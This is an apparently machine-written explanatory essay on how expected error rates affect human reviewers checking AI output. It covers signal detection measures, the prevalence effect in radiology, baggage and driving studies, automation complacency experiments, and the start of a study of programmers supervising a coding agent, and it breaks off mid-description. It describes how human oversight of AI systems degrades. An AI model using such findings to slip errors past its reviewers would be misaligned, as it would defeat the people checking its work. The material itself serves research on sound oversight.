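# How Expected Error Rates Affect People's Detection of Errors in AI Output

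## How people's checking of AI output is measured

Organisations that use AI systems to write documents, sort cases or make decisions often have a person check the results before anyone relies on them. How many errors that person catches depends on their knowledge, the time they have and how many errors they expect to find. In the 1940s, psychologists began studying people who watch for rare events, first at radar screens and later on production lines and in control rooms. Experiments on people checking the output of language models (AI systems that generate text) are much more recent, so many conclusions about human review of AI still rest on the older work.

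A lawyer who reviews briefs drafted by a language model either approves each draft for filing or sends it back as wrong. She may expect an error in 1 draft out of 100, or in 1 out of 5. Even if the drafts are the same, she will probably catch fewer errors when she expects fewer, since people tend to miss more of whatever they look for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A lower count of errors caught could mean that she has become worse at seeing errors, or that she sees them as well as before but is more reluctant to report them, and a little arithmetic can separate these possibilities.

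### Four outcomes and two measures

When the lawyer reports a wrong draft, she scores a hit; when she passes one, a miss. Reporting a correct draft as wrong is a false alarm. Passing a correct draft is a correct rejection, an awkward name, since what she rejects is the idea that the draft contains an error. Suppose she checks 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Reports an error | Passes the draft | Total |
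|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 35 hits | 15 misses | 50 |
| Correct drafts | 19 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 950 |

Her hit rate is 35/50, or 0.70, and her false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 0.02. She misses 15 errors, so about 1.6% of the drafts she passes are wrong. She judges 966 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, but a person who passed every draft unread would judge 950 correctly, so accuracy alone is nearly useless when errors are rare. The hit rate alone is no better, because a person who reported every draft would have a hit rate of 1.0.

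Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, deals with this by using both rates together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions among its later uses. The theory treats each draft as arousing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong drafts arouse more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some correct drafts look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer reports any draft whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them:

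d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. z(0.5) is 0, higher proportions give positive values, and lower ones give negative values. For the lawyer, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.02) is −2.054, so d′ is about 2.58 and c is about 0.76. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell wrong drafts from correct ones. With a d′ of 2.58, the theory predicts she would pick out the wrong draft about 97 times in 100 if given one wrong and one correct draft side by side. The positive c means she leans toward passing drafts.

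Some experimenters report β instead of c. β is the height of the wrong-draft curve at the threshold divided by the height of the correct-draft curve at the same point. The lawyer's β is about 7.2, so she reports a draft only when a wrong draft would be at least seven times as likely as a correct one to produce what she noticed. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many researchers now prefer c, partly because β changes with sensitivity.

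If the lawyer moved her criterion to zero and kept the same sensitivity, her hit rate would rise to 0.90 and her false-alarm rate to 0.10. She would miss 5 errors instead of 15, but send back about 94 correct drafts instead of 19. Whether that is better depends on how much a missed error and a needless second look would each harm the firm, which d′ and c do not measure.

The two measures also help to explain changes in performance. Suppose the lawyer's hits fall from 35 to 25 out of 50. If her false alarms also fall, from 19 to about 5, her sensitivity is unchanged and her criterion has risen to 1.29. If she still raises 19 false alarms, d′ has dropped to 2.05. (In that case c also rises somewhat, because the midpoint it is measured from has moved.) The two cases need different remedies, but a manager who knew only the number of errors caught could not tell them apart. Stanislaw and Todorov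 give an example from medicine. In the 1940s, radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays, and researchers found that this was partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion first and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

An experiment from 1969 bears more directly on the lawyer's situation. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a historical review of research on sustained attention, describe how people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. Such targets appeared on anything from 2% to 36% of trials. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, the pattern that a falling criterion produces. (Klein and Feltmate's own sentence on the criterion has it moving toward caution instead. That looks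 like a slip, since a more cautious observer would report less of everything.)

### Where the measures can mislead

The formula for d′ gives a value independent of the criterion only if suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread, for both correct and wrong drafts. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect", and researchers cannot test it with pass-or-reject decisions. They can test it with graded judgements, for instance by having the lawyer mark every draft from 1 (surely correct) to 6 (surely wrong). There is some reason to doubt the assumption for AI drafts, because a few errors are obvious and others are undetectable from the draft itself, so suspicion probably varies more among wrong drafts than among correct ones.

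When errors are rare, the hit rate is also based on few cases. At an error rate of 1 in 100, the lawyer's 1,000 drafts contain ten errors, and each miss lowers her hit rate by ten percentage points. If she catches all ten, her hit rate is 1 and its z value is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of wrong and correct drafts. Another replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of wrong drafts. Both turn ten out of ten into about 0.95. A very high d′ based on a handful of errors is therefore not very reliable.

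A less obvious problem arises when a reviewer leaves some of the output unread. An observer who stops attending for part of a session produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so the totals resemble those of someone with a higher criterion and lower sensitivity, a point Klein and Feltmate trace to work from 1963. Suppose the lawyer reads half the drafts as carefully as before and passes the other half unread. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate both halve, to 0.35 and 0.01. Her d′ then appears to drop from 2.58 to 1.94 and her c to rise from 0.76 to 1.36, although she judges the drafts she reads just as she did before. Interpreting such scores therefore requires some record of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

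### True, told and experienced error rates

"The error rate" can mean several things in a study of reviewers. The true error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, which is 5% in the lawyer's case. The firm may have told her it was 1%, perhaps because the vendor measured the system on easier documents. The rate she experiences can differ from both. If a colleague confirms or corrects each of her reports, she learns of 35 errors in 1,000 drafts, or 3.5%, because nobody tells her about the 15 she missed. With no feedback, she can only count her own 54 reports, which include false alarms. At a true rate of 5%, a run of 20 drafts also has about a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a new reviewer may well spend her first day believing that the system makes none.

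A reviewer's expected error rate is the rate she comes to believe from these sources. If she expects few errors, she may miss more of them, notice fewer, and then expect even fewer.

An experimenter can change the told rate with one sentence of instructions and give everyone the same material, so any change in hits comes from that sentence. Changing the experienced rate normally requires changing the material, which also changes the true rate. Participants then differ in how often they have found an error, how often they have had to respond, and how much practice they have had with errors. A result from one kind of experiment therefore does not automatically carry over to the other.

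### Vigilance decrement, complacency and automation bias

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on. Research on it began with a military problem. *Workload Transition* describes radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay who missed more of the blips from German U-boats the longer they watched, though they were well trained and motivated. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, and that he reproduced the decline in the laboratory with an artificial clock. Since 1963 researchers have disagreed about whether observers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion for reporting a signal.

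Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than one should because it has been reliable. The best-known statement of the problem is by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants and flight decks where designers had automated normal operation and left a person to watch for trouble. She argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, people can tick a sign-off box under an AI draft without checking the draft.

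Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty. The plant has a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it decides well. She called this "an impossible task". Her paper draws on other people's studies and industrial experience and reports no new experiment. Part of her argument applies poorly to the lawyer, who can take time over a brief, whereas a plant operator cannot keep pace with a controller in real time. But the lawyer still faces time pressure when there are many drafts to check, because the firm saves no time if checking a draft takes as long as writing one.

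Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions of complacency generally share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some proper rate, and performs worse as a result. Some researchers infer complacency only when the person has missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues observe that this is somewhat circular, because the missed failure is then the only evidence of the complacency that is supposed to explain it. Eye-tracking partly avoids this problem because it records where people look whether or not anything goes wrong, and operators who missed failures did look less at the automated display. The proper rate of checking is still a matter of judgement. A lawyer who opens one cited case in ten may be careless or sensible, depending on how often the citations are wrong.

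Automation bias is following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had usually treated it separately from complacency, and proposes explaining both in terms of attention. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A lawyer who stops opening citations because the last two hundred were sound is complacent. She shows automation bias if she wonders whether a case supports the argument and settles the doubt by rereading the model's confident summary of it.

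### How checking text differs from searching an image

Most of the experiments behind these terms used targets that a person could see, such as a blip, a larger disk, or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The weapon may be hard to find, but a screener who looks at the right spot can see it. A spelling mistake is also visible on the page, but length alone makes text harder to check than these examples suggest. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, remarks that spotting a spelling mistake in one sentence is straightforward and that reviewing a long text is more challenging.

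Many errors in language model output cannot be detected from the text alone. A model can cite a case that does not exist as fluently, and in the same correct format, as one that does. It can also cite a real case for something the court never held. However closely a lawyer reads, her sensitivity (d′) to such errors is close to zero until she opens a legal database. Her sensitivity may then be nearly perfect for the invented case, while the misdescribed one will take her longer to check. Her sensitivity therefore depends heavily on whether she decides to look things up. In the disk experiment, everyone saw the whole display, so expectation could act mainly on readiness to respond. With text, someone who expects 1 error in 100 may also gather less evidence, which would lower her measured sensitivity along with her willingness to report errors.

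The variety of errors also makes scoring harder. Suppose that 30 of the lawyer's 50 wrong drafts contradict themselves and the other 20 contain an invented citation. Her 35 hits could consist of all 30 contradictions and only 5 of the citations. Her hit rate would then be 0.70 overall, but 1.00 for contradictions and 0.25 for citations. A different mix of errors the next month would change her overall score even if she detected each type as well as before. A draft can also contain several errors, or be wrong in a different place from the one she objects to. If she sends back a draft because of a sentence that was fine and misses the false citation below it, a count of drafts still records a hit.

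Finally, measuring how well people detect errors requires knowing which drafts were wrong. An experimenter who puts a weapon into an image knows the answer in advance. A firm that reviews real AI output sees the errors its lawyers report, but it learns of the ones they missed only if someone rechecks the approved drafts against the sources or a court finds the errors.

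## Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

Much of the evidence on the prevalence effect comes from searches of pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays, with overlapping, half-transparent objects on a speckled background. They could look for as long as they liked. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

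Suppose these rates held for people checking AI output, and a system improved from an error in 1 out of 10 outputs to an error in 1 out of 100. In 1,000 outputs, the old system would make 100 errors and its reviewers would miss 16 of them. The new system would make 10 and its reviewers would miss 3. Errors would fall tenfold, but missed errors would fall only about fivefold, because reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

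Later experiments found a shift in the same direction. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low rate of targets (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher at the low rate, a very large effect for psychology, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The average is probably somewhat too high. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, although Caruso and colleagues think differences in design are the more likely reason. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

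### Radiologists, screeners and drivers

Volunteers with nothing at stake may not behave like people doing their jobs. Breast cancer screening offers a test because cancers are rare and finding them is important. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Each mammogram went to one radiologist, and 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) were missed. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours,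 where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

The cancers were therefore visible to these readers. But the laboratory differed from the clinic in another way besides its higher rate of cancer, because the radiologists knew that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues reply that this should, if anything, have made them more careful in the clinic. A higher criterion also doesn't seem to explain all the extra misses in the clinic. The false alarm rate fell only from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. From the published rates, d′ works out to about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, or interruptions may have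 made them less accurate, but it is hard to tell with only 100 cases.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. A baggage-screening game for phones gave a more extreme result. Players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Expectation probably does not explain all of that gap, since a player who has rarely seen an item may not know what it looks like.

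There is at least one contrary result. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) reports that even novices did not miss rarer lesions more often, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

Drivers have much less time to look than radiologists do. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed 16 licensed drivers third-of-a-second dashboard camera clips and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and 20 of 500 in another, on a different day. After each answer the drivers learned whether it was right.

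| | Hazard in 50% of clips | Hazard in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |

The change in d′ could have been due to chance. People also get less practice with hazards when a session has fewer of them, so Kosovicheva and colleagues checked the first 40 trials of the 50% session, which contained about 20 hazards, and found nearly the same miss rate (18.9%) as in the full session. In another experiment, people missed 36.6% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of trials and 56.9% when they appeared in 1%. However, the 1% session had only five hazards, so each miss changed a person's miss rate by 20 percentage points. Warning people about the effect did not noticeably reduce it.

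### A higher threshold and a shorter search

The leading explanation involves two decisions that people make when they search. One is how much evidence to require before reporting something, known as the criterion. For example, a baggage screener might see a dark shape that could be a wrench. If half of all bags contain a tool, the shape is well worth reporting. If one bag in a hundred does, most such shapes turn out to be harmless, and she learns to wait for a clearer outline. She then sees a real wrench at an awkward angle and lets it through because its outline isn't clear enough.

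The other decision is when to stop looking. Nothing in a bag without a tool signals that the search is complete, so the screener needs some rule for giving up. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up a little sooner after each correct "no tool" and slow down after a miss. When tools are rare, almost every quick "no" is right, so the time spent on each bag shrinks until it is shorter than the time people usually need to find a tool. The screener may then miss a wrench in plain view because she moves on before looking at it.

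Both can happen to a lawyer who checks AI drafts. When errors were common, she might have sent a draft back because its summary of a judgment went slightly too far. Now that they are rare, she lets a similar summary stand because her criterion is higher. She may also stop after opening six of a draft's ten citations. If an invented case is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, she can catch at most 60% of them on average, however well she judges the ones she opens. A rule that reviewers must open every citation would help with the second problem but do little for the first.

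Counts of hits and false alarms only roughly distinguish the two explanations, because both counts tend to fall in either case. d′ drops when people search less, as it did for the lawyer who left half her drafts unread. Tiredness can also lower d′, so a drop does not prove that people gave up early.

The time people take to answer "absent" is better evidence, and eye-tracking is better still because it shows whether they ever looked at a target they missed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as targets become rarer in baggage search, hits and false alarms fall, and searchers answer "absent" sooner and look at fewer objects.

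The road clips lasted only a third of a second, too short for anyone to quit searching early, yet the miss rate still doubled. Evidently, a higher criterion can produce the effect without early quitting. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also rejects the quitting explanation for searches of moving displays. For still images that people can study at leisure, however, the eye-tracking results suggest that early quitting does contribute.

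### How many errors an ideal reviewer would miss

A higher criterion is not necessarily a fault. Kosovicheva and colleagues note that decision theory defines a best criterion, which depends on how common errors are and on the payoffs of each outcome. The derivation here assumes, as before, that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for correct and wrong drafts.

Let x be the suspicion a draft arouses, in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages. Correct drafts then average −d′/2 and wrong drafts +d′/2. Dividing the height of the wrong-draft curve at x by the height of the correct-draft curve gives e^(d′x). If p is the error rate, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a draft with suspicion x is wrong:

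odds = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

The reviewer should report the draft when these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, this means reporting whenever e^(d′x) is greater than

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

So β is the odds against an error times the relative cost of a false alarm. Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the best criterion:

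c* = ln β / d′

A reviewer who uses this criterion misses a share Φ(c* − d′/2) of the errors, where Φ is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a given point. Her false-alarm rate is Φ(−c* − d′/2). For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, the results are:

| Error rate | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | β | c* | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
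| 10% | 1 | 9 | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

Her ability is the same in every row. In the third row she misses nearly three-quarters of the errors, which is the best she can do if a needless second look is as bad as a missed error. She would make about eight mistakes in 1,000 drafts (seven misses and one false alarm), compared with ten for someone who passed every draft unread.

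In the last row, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This cancels the 99-to-1 odds against an error, so her criterion returns to zero. She misses one error in ten instead of seven in ten, but sends back about 105 correct drafts instead of one. An organisation that wants few misses when errors are rare must either accept about that many false alarms or raise d′ by giving reviewers better ways to check. If colleagues complain about every draft she sends back, while a client bears the harm from errors she passes, she may apply a criterion that suits her own interests rather than the firm's.

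Real people seem to follow the formula only loosely. At a hazard rate of 4% and equal costs, the drivers' best criterion was about 1.26, which would have made them miss half of the hazards. Their actual criterion was 0.99. At 50% the best value was 0 and theirs was 0.24. They moved in the right direction, by 0.75 where an ideal observer would have moved by 1.26. Unequal costs do not rescue the formula either. The 50% session implies that drivers treated a false alarm as 1.7 times as bad as a miss, and the 4% session implies that they treated a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. (These are calculations from group averages, so they say little about any one driver.)

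The formula also shows why the effect should be small for obvious errors. With equal costs, the ideal reviewer's miss rates at three levels of sensitivity are:

| Error rate | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2.5 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| 10% | 96% | 36% | 7% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 72% | 20% |

With a d′ of 4, a drop in the error rate from 50% to 10% raises the miss rate by only five percentage points, which a small experiment could easily fail to detect. This may be what happened in the medical study that found no effect. With a d′ of 1 and errors in 1% of drafts, a draft almost never looks suspicious enough to justify a report, so the ideal reviewer passes practically everything.

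### Hasty key presses

A simpler explanation for many of the laboratory misses is that someone who has pressed the "absent" key fifty times in a row may press it again before she can stop herself, and see the target just as the picture disappears. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults at Duke University, who looked for a tool among 3 to 18 photographs of objects. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

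| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before the corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first. Of the corrections people made with the key, 94% were to misses, so they must often have known that they had just missed a tool. Even without the key, people slowed down after a miss, though nobody had told them about it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not influence the error rate when people can correct themselves.

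The data don't fully support that conclusion. Misses in the group with the correction key still rose from 4% to 10%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect of that size. The task was also fairly easy, because the photographs were spaced apart on a white background. Accidental key presses probably make up a larger share of misses when people can recognise a target at once than when the target is hard to identify.

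Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with experiments in which people still missed some types of rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Caruso and colleagues later included these experiments in their analysis. Kosovicheva and colleagues also let a new group of drivers change each answer before moving on. The drivers still missed 34.1% of hazards at the 4% rate, compared with 18.0% at the 50% rate. Even when people do correct a miss, this does not prove that they had pressed the wrong key. They may have stopped searching too soon, then recognised the target because they kept thinking about the picture after answering.

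Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which a warning after very fast answers slowed people down, but misses stayed relatively high. This could mean that haste is not the only cause of the effect. But they suggest that people may have avoided the warning by waiting before they started to search, and so gained no searching time. If so, a minimum time per item would not guarantee that reviewers search for longer.

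Slips are a less plausible explanation for the radiologists' misses. Fleck and Mitroff themselves point out that image readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cite a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on readers' accuracy. That study measured how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases across all possible criteria, so it would not have detected a change of criterion. Evans and colleagues report that the study's researchers later reanalysed the data and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as expected from a criterion shift.

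Hasty key presses thus account for a good part of the effect in quick, easy tasks, but much less of it in other tasks. Some researchers now design their experiments to exclude these presses. For example, in *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had people searching mammograms confirm every answer with another key press, and scored only the confirmed answer.

### Feedback after each answer

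Feedback affects how much rarity increases misses, and most reviewers of AI output do not learn straight away whether each decision was right. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling drivers whether each answer was correct, the effect of rarity all but disappeared: drivers missed 26.6% of hazards when the hazard rate was 4% and 23.6% when it was 50%. When drivers were told only about the hazards they had missed, they missed 25.6% and 16.1%. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the criterion shift was nearly one standard deviation larger with feedback on every trial than with no feedback.

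The likely reason is that people learn from feedback how rare targets are. When targets appear 4% of the time, someone who keeps answering "no hazard" is usually told that she is correct. Without feedback, she may take her long run of "no" answers as a sign that she is overlooking things. In some tasks, removing feedback reverses the effect. People sorting coloured patches into blue and purple began to call more of the ambiguous patches blue when blue ones became rare, provided that nobody told them whether they were right. Similarly, a lawyer who has found no serious error in AI drafts for weeks might start to send them back over style.

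Yet people can miss more targets when targets are rare even if they get no feedback, as Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did. The volunteers were told before each block whether tools would be common or rare, but the drivers were told too, and that was not enough to produce the effect in them. The difference may be partly that people can form a habit of pressing one key without feedback, and most of the misses in Fleck and Mitroff's study came from that habit. Radiologists know from years of work that cancers are rare, whatever they are told about the day's cases.

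### From images to text

Few experiments have varied how often a text contains an error and then counted what readers missed, and even fewer have done so with language model output. Caruso and colleagues pooled only visual search studies, which excluded any proofreading experiments. The materials were medical images, baggage, objects, shapes and letters, and the letter tasks involved finding one letter among others, not reading. The argument that readers also miss more errors in text when errors are rare therefore rests mostly on whether the same causes are present.

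A rise in the criterion seems the most likely to carry over to reviewing AI output. It requires only that a reviewer be unsure and have some idea of how often errors occur. Researchers have found it in judgements that involve little visual search, such as whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar face or whether a blood cell is cancerous. Deciding whether a summary overstates a court's ruling is a similar judgement. The effect should be strongest in doubtful cases like these and weak for obvious errors, such as two different dates for the same hearing.

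Early quitting could be a bigger problem in text than in images. A reader, like a radiologist viewing a mammogram, decides how long to spend. Giving up early saves about a second in the laboratory, but a lawyer who doesn't open a cited case may save ten minutes, which makes the temptation greater (and sometimes makes skipping the check reasonable). A reader who reaches the end of a document can also feel that she has finished, even if she has compared none of its claims with a source. The eye-tracking measures would not detect this, because her eyes did pass over any false citation.

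Slips of the finger should matter little when someone reviews a legal brief, since nobody approves one by reflex. They could matter when a person clears hundreds of short chatbot replies or content labels an hour with a single key, because that work closely resembles the laboratory task. An "undo" button would be a simple precaution.

The lack of feedback suggests that the effect is weaker in text. If a firm never tells its reviewers which of their approvals were wrong, the road experiments suggest that rarity alone may not shift their criterion much. But reviewers who know the system's reputation, or who have used it for a year, may behave more like the radiologists than the drivers.

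It is also unclear whether a reader's expectations would depend on the share of drafts that contain errors or the share of statements that are wrong. Each trial of the baggage task had one picture, one possible tool and one answer, so there was only one rate. Suppose that 5% of AI drafts contain a single false statement and that each draft makes 100 statements a lawyer could check. Errors then occur in 1 draft out of 20 but in only 1 statement out of 2,000. A lawyer who judges whole drafts would be in a similar position to the drivers at a 4% hazard rate, while one who judges each statement separately would face errors rarer than even the rarest items in the baggage game. An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the length of the drafts while keeping the share of wrong drafts fixed.

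## How a run of correct output changes checking

A lawyer who checks AI drafts may never be told how often they are wrong, but she can still form an expectation of the error rate from the drafts she has checked. Each new draft can change that expectation, by an amount that depends on how she weighs old drafts against recent ones.

Suppose someone checking AI drafts starts by expecting an error in 1 out of 10, about as firmly as if she had already seen ten drafts, one of them wrong. If she gives every draft the same weight, her expected error rate after n more drafts with k errors is (k + 1) / (n + 10). If she relies mostly on recent drafts, a simple model moves her expectation a tenth of the way toward 0% after each correct draft and a tenth of the way toward 100% after each error.

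| | Expected error rate, all drafts weighted equally | Expected error rate, recent drafts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After 40 correct drafts | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| After one error | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| After 10 more correct drafts | 3.3% | 3.5% |

Forty correct drafts in a row are weak evidence that a system is nearly perfect, since even at a true error rate of 5%, about one in eight runs of 40 drafts would contain no errors. Yet such a run could make a reviewer miss many more errors if it lowers the error rate she expects. Under the signal detection formula for the best criterion, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who thinks misses and false alarms are equally bad would miss 36% of errors when she expects a rate of 10%, and 62% when she expects 2%.

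### Constant and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran what they describe as the first experiment to show that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer drifted from the middle of its gauge. Usually the automation detected and corrected this. When it did not, the person had ten seconds to press a key.

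| Group | Malfunctions the automation caught in each ten-minute block | Malfunctions left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Varying reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The experimenters told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also asked them to concentrate on the other two tasks. Detection rates in the constant and varying groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes, but did in every later block. After the fourth block, people in the varying group caught more than 80% of the automation's failures, while detection stayed low in the constant groups. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that people who monitored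 the gauges without automation while doing the other tasks caught over 70% of malfunctions. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, so people had to catch all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant groups then improved, but still caught fewer than the varying group.

Before the shutdown, each member of the varying group had 45 failures to catch. Members of the constant groups had either 20 or 70, which also averages 45. The groups therefore got the same amount of practice on average, but the pattern of failures over time differed.

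More surprisingly, the two constant groups did not differ reliably, although one faced three and a half times as many failures as the other. Given the prevalence effect, the group with fewer failures should have missed a larger share of them. But the experiment had only 24 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Merritt and colleagues also cite a study in which people did detect more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

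Parasuraman and colleagues explain their result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time they encounter it in the same way. Automation that keeps changing would prevent this. A simpler possibility is that people in the varying group noticed when the automation got worse, which reminded them every 20 minutes that it could fail. The constant groups also had little chance to correct a wrong impression. A malfunction that they missed disappeared by itself after ten seconds, so someone looking at the fuel tanks would not have known that the automation had failed.

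Reviewers could check briefs less effectively when an AI system drafts them equally well every month than when its quality varies from month to month, even if the total number of errors is the same. Firms would not want a less consistent system for that reason, but they could vary the error rate reviewers see by planting known errors in the drafts.

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently and the pattern of reliability made no difference, as Parasuraman and colleagues also found. This suggests that people had moved their attention to the tasks they did by hand. Researchers who tried to counter this by putting the automated display in the middle of the screen did not succeed, Merritt and colleagues report. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson partially replicated the 1993 experiment. Gouraud and colleagues cite their work, along with two other studies, as evidence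 that people look at the raw readings less often with automation than under manual control. (Whether that is a mistake depends on how reliable the automation is and on what a missed failure costs.)

The result for people who only monitored gauges is encouraging for reviewers whose only task is to review, but it may not apply to text. Watching four gauges takes almost no effort for someone with nothing else to do, whereas a lawyer who is only reviewing still saves time each time she doesn't open a cited case.

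### One failure after a clean record

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed every five minutes on average, so no participant saw a long run without a failure. Molloy and Parasuraman tested a longer run in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who watched a complex display while doing other tasks, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to watch the complex display noticed it equally often early and late, which fits the earlier finding about competing tasks.

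However, people who only had to watch a simple display, with no other task to distract them, also did worse late in the session. A late failure follows a longer run without failures but also more minutes of monotonous watching, so fatigue or boredom could explain some of the decline. The design cannot separate these effects from a change in expectation.

Attention can also drift without a second task. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots flew approaches with different levels of automation. At higher levels, when the pilots did not need to interact with the system, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees attention for such thoughts, but mind wandering may also come first and make people complacent.

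### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for similar changes in people who supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had started checking more after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

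In the experiment that followed, 36 people who knew at least basic Python asked the agent for six short functions, in two rounds of three. Each round contained one correct function and two with defects. Visible defects failed the automatic checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem, while silent defects passed the checks. One function with a silent defect was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should have been zero. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions.

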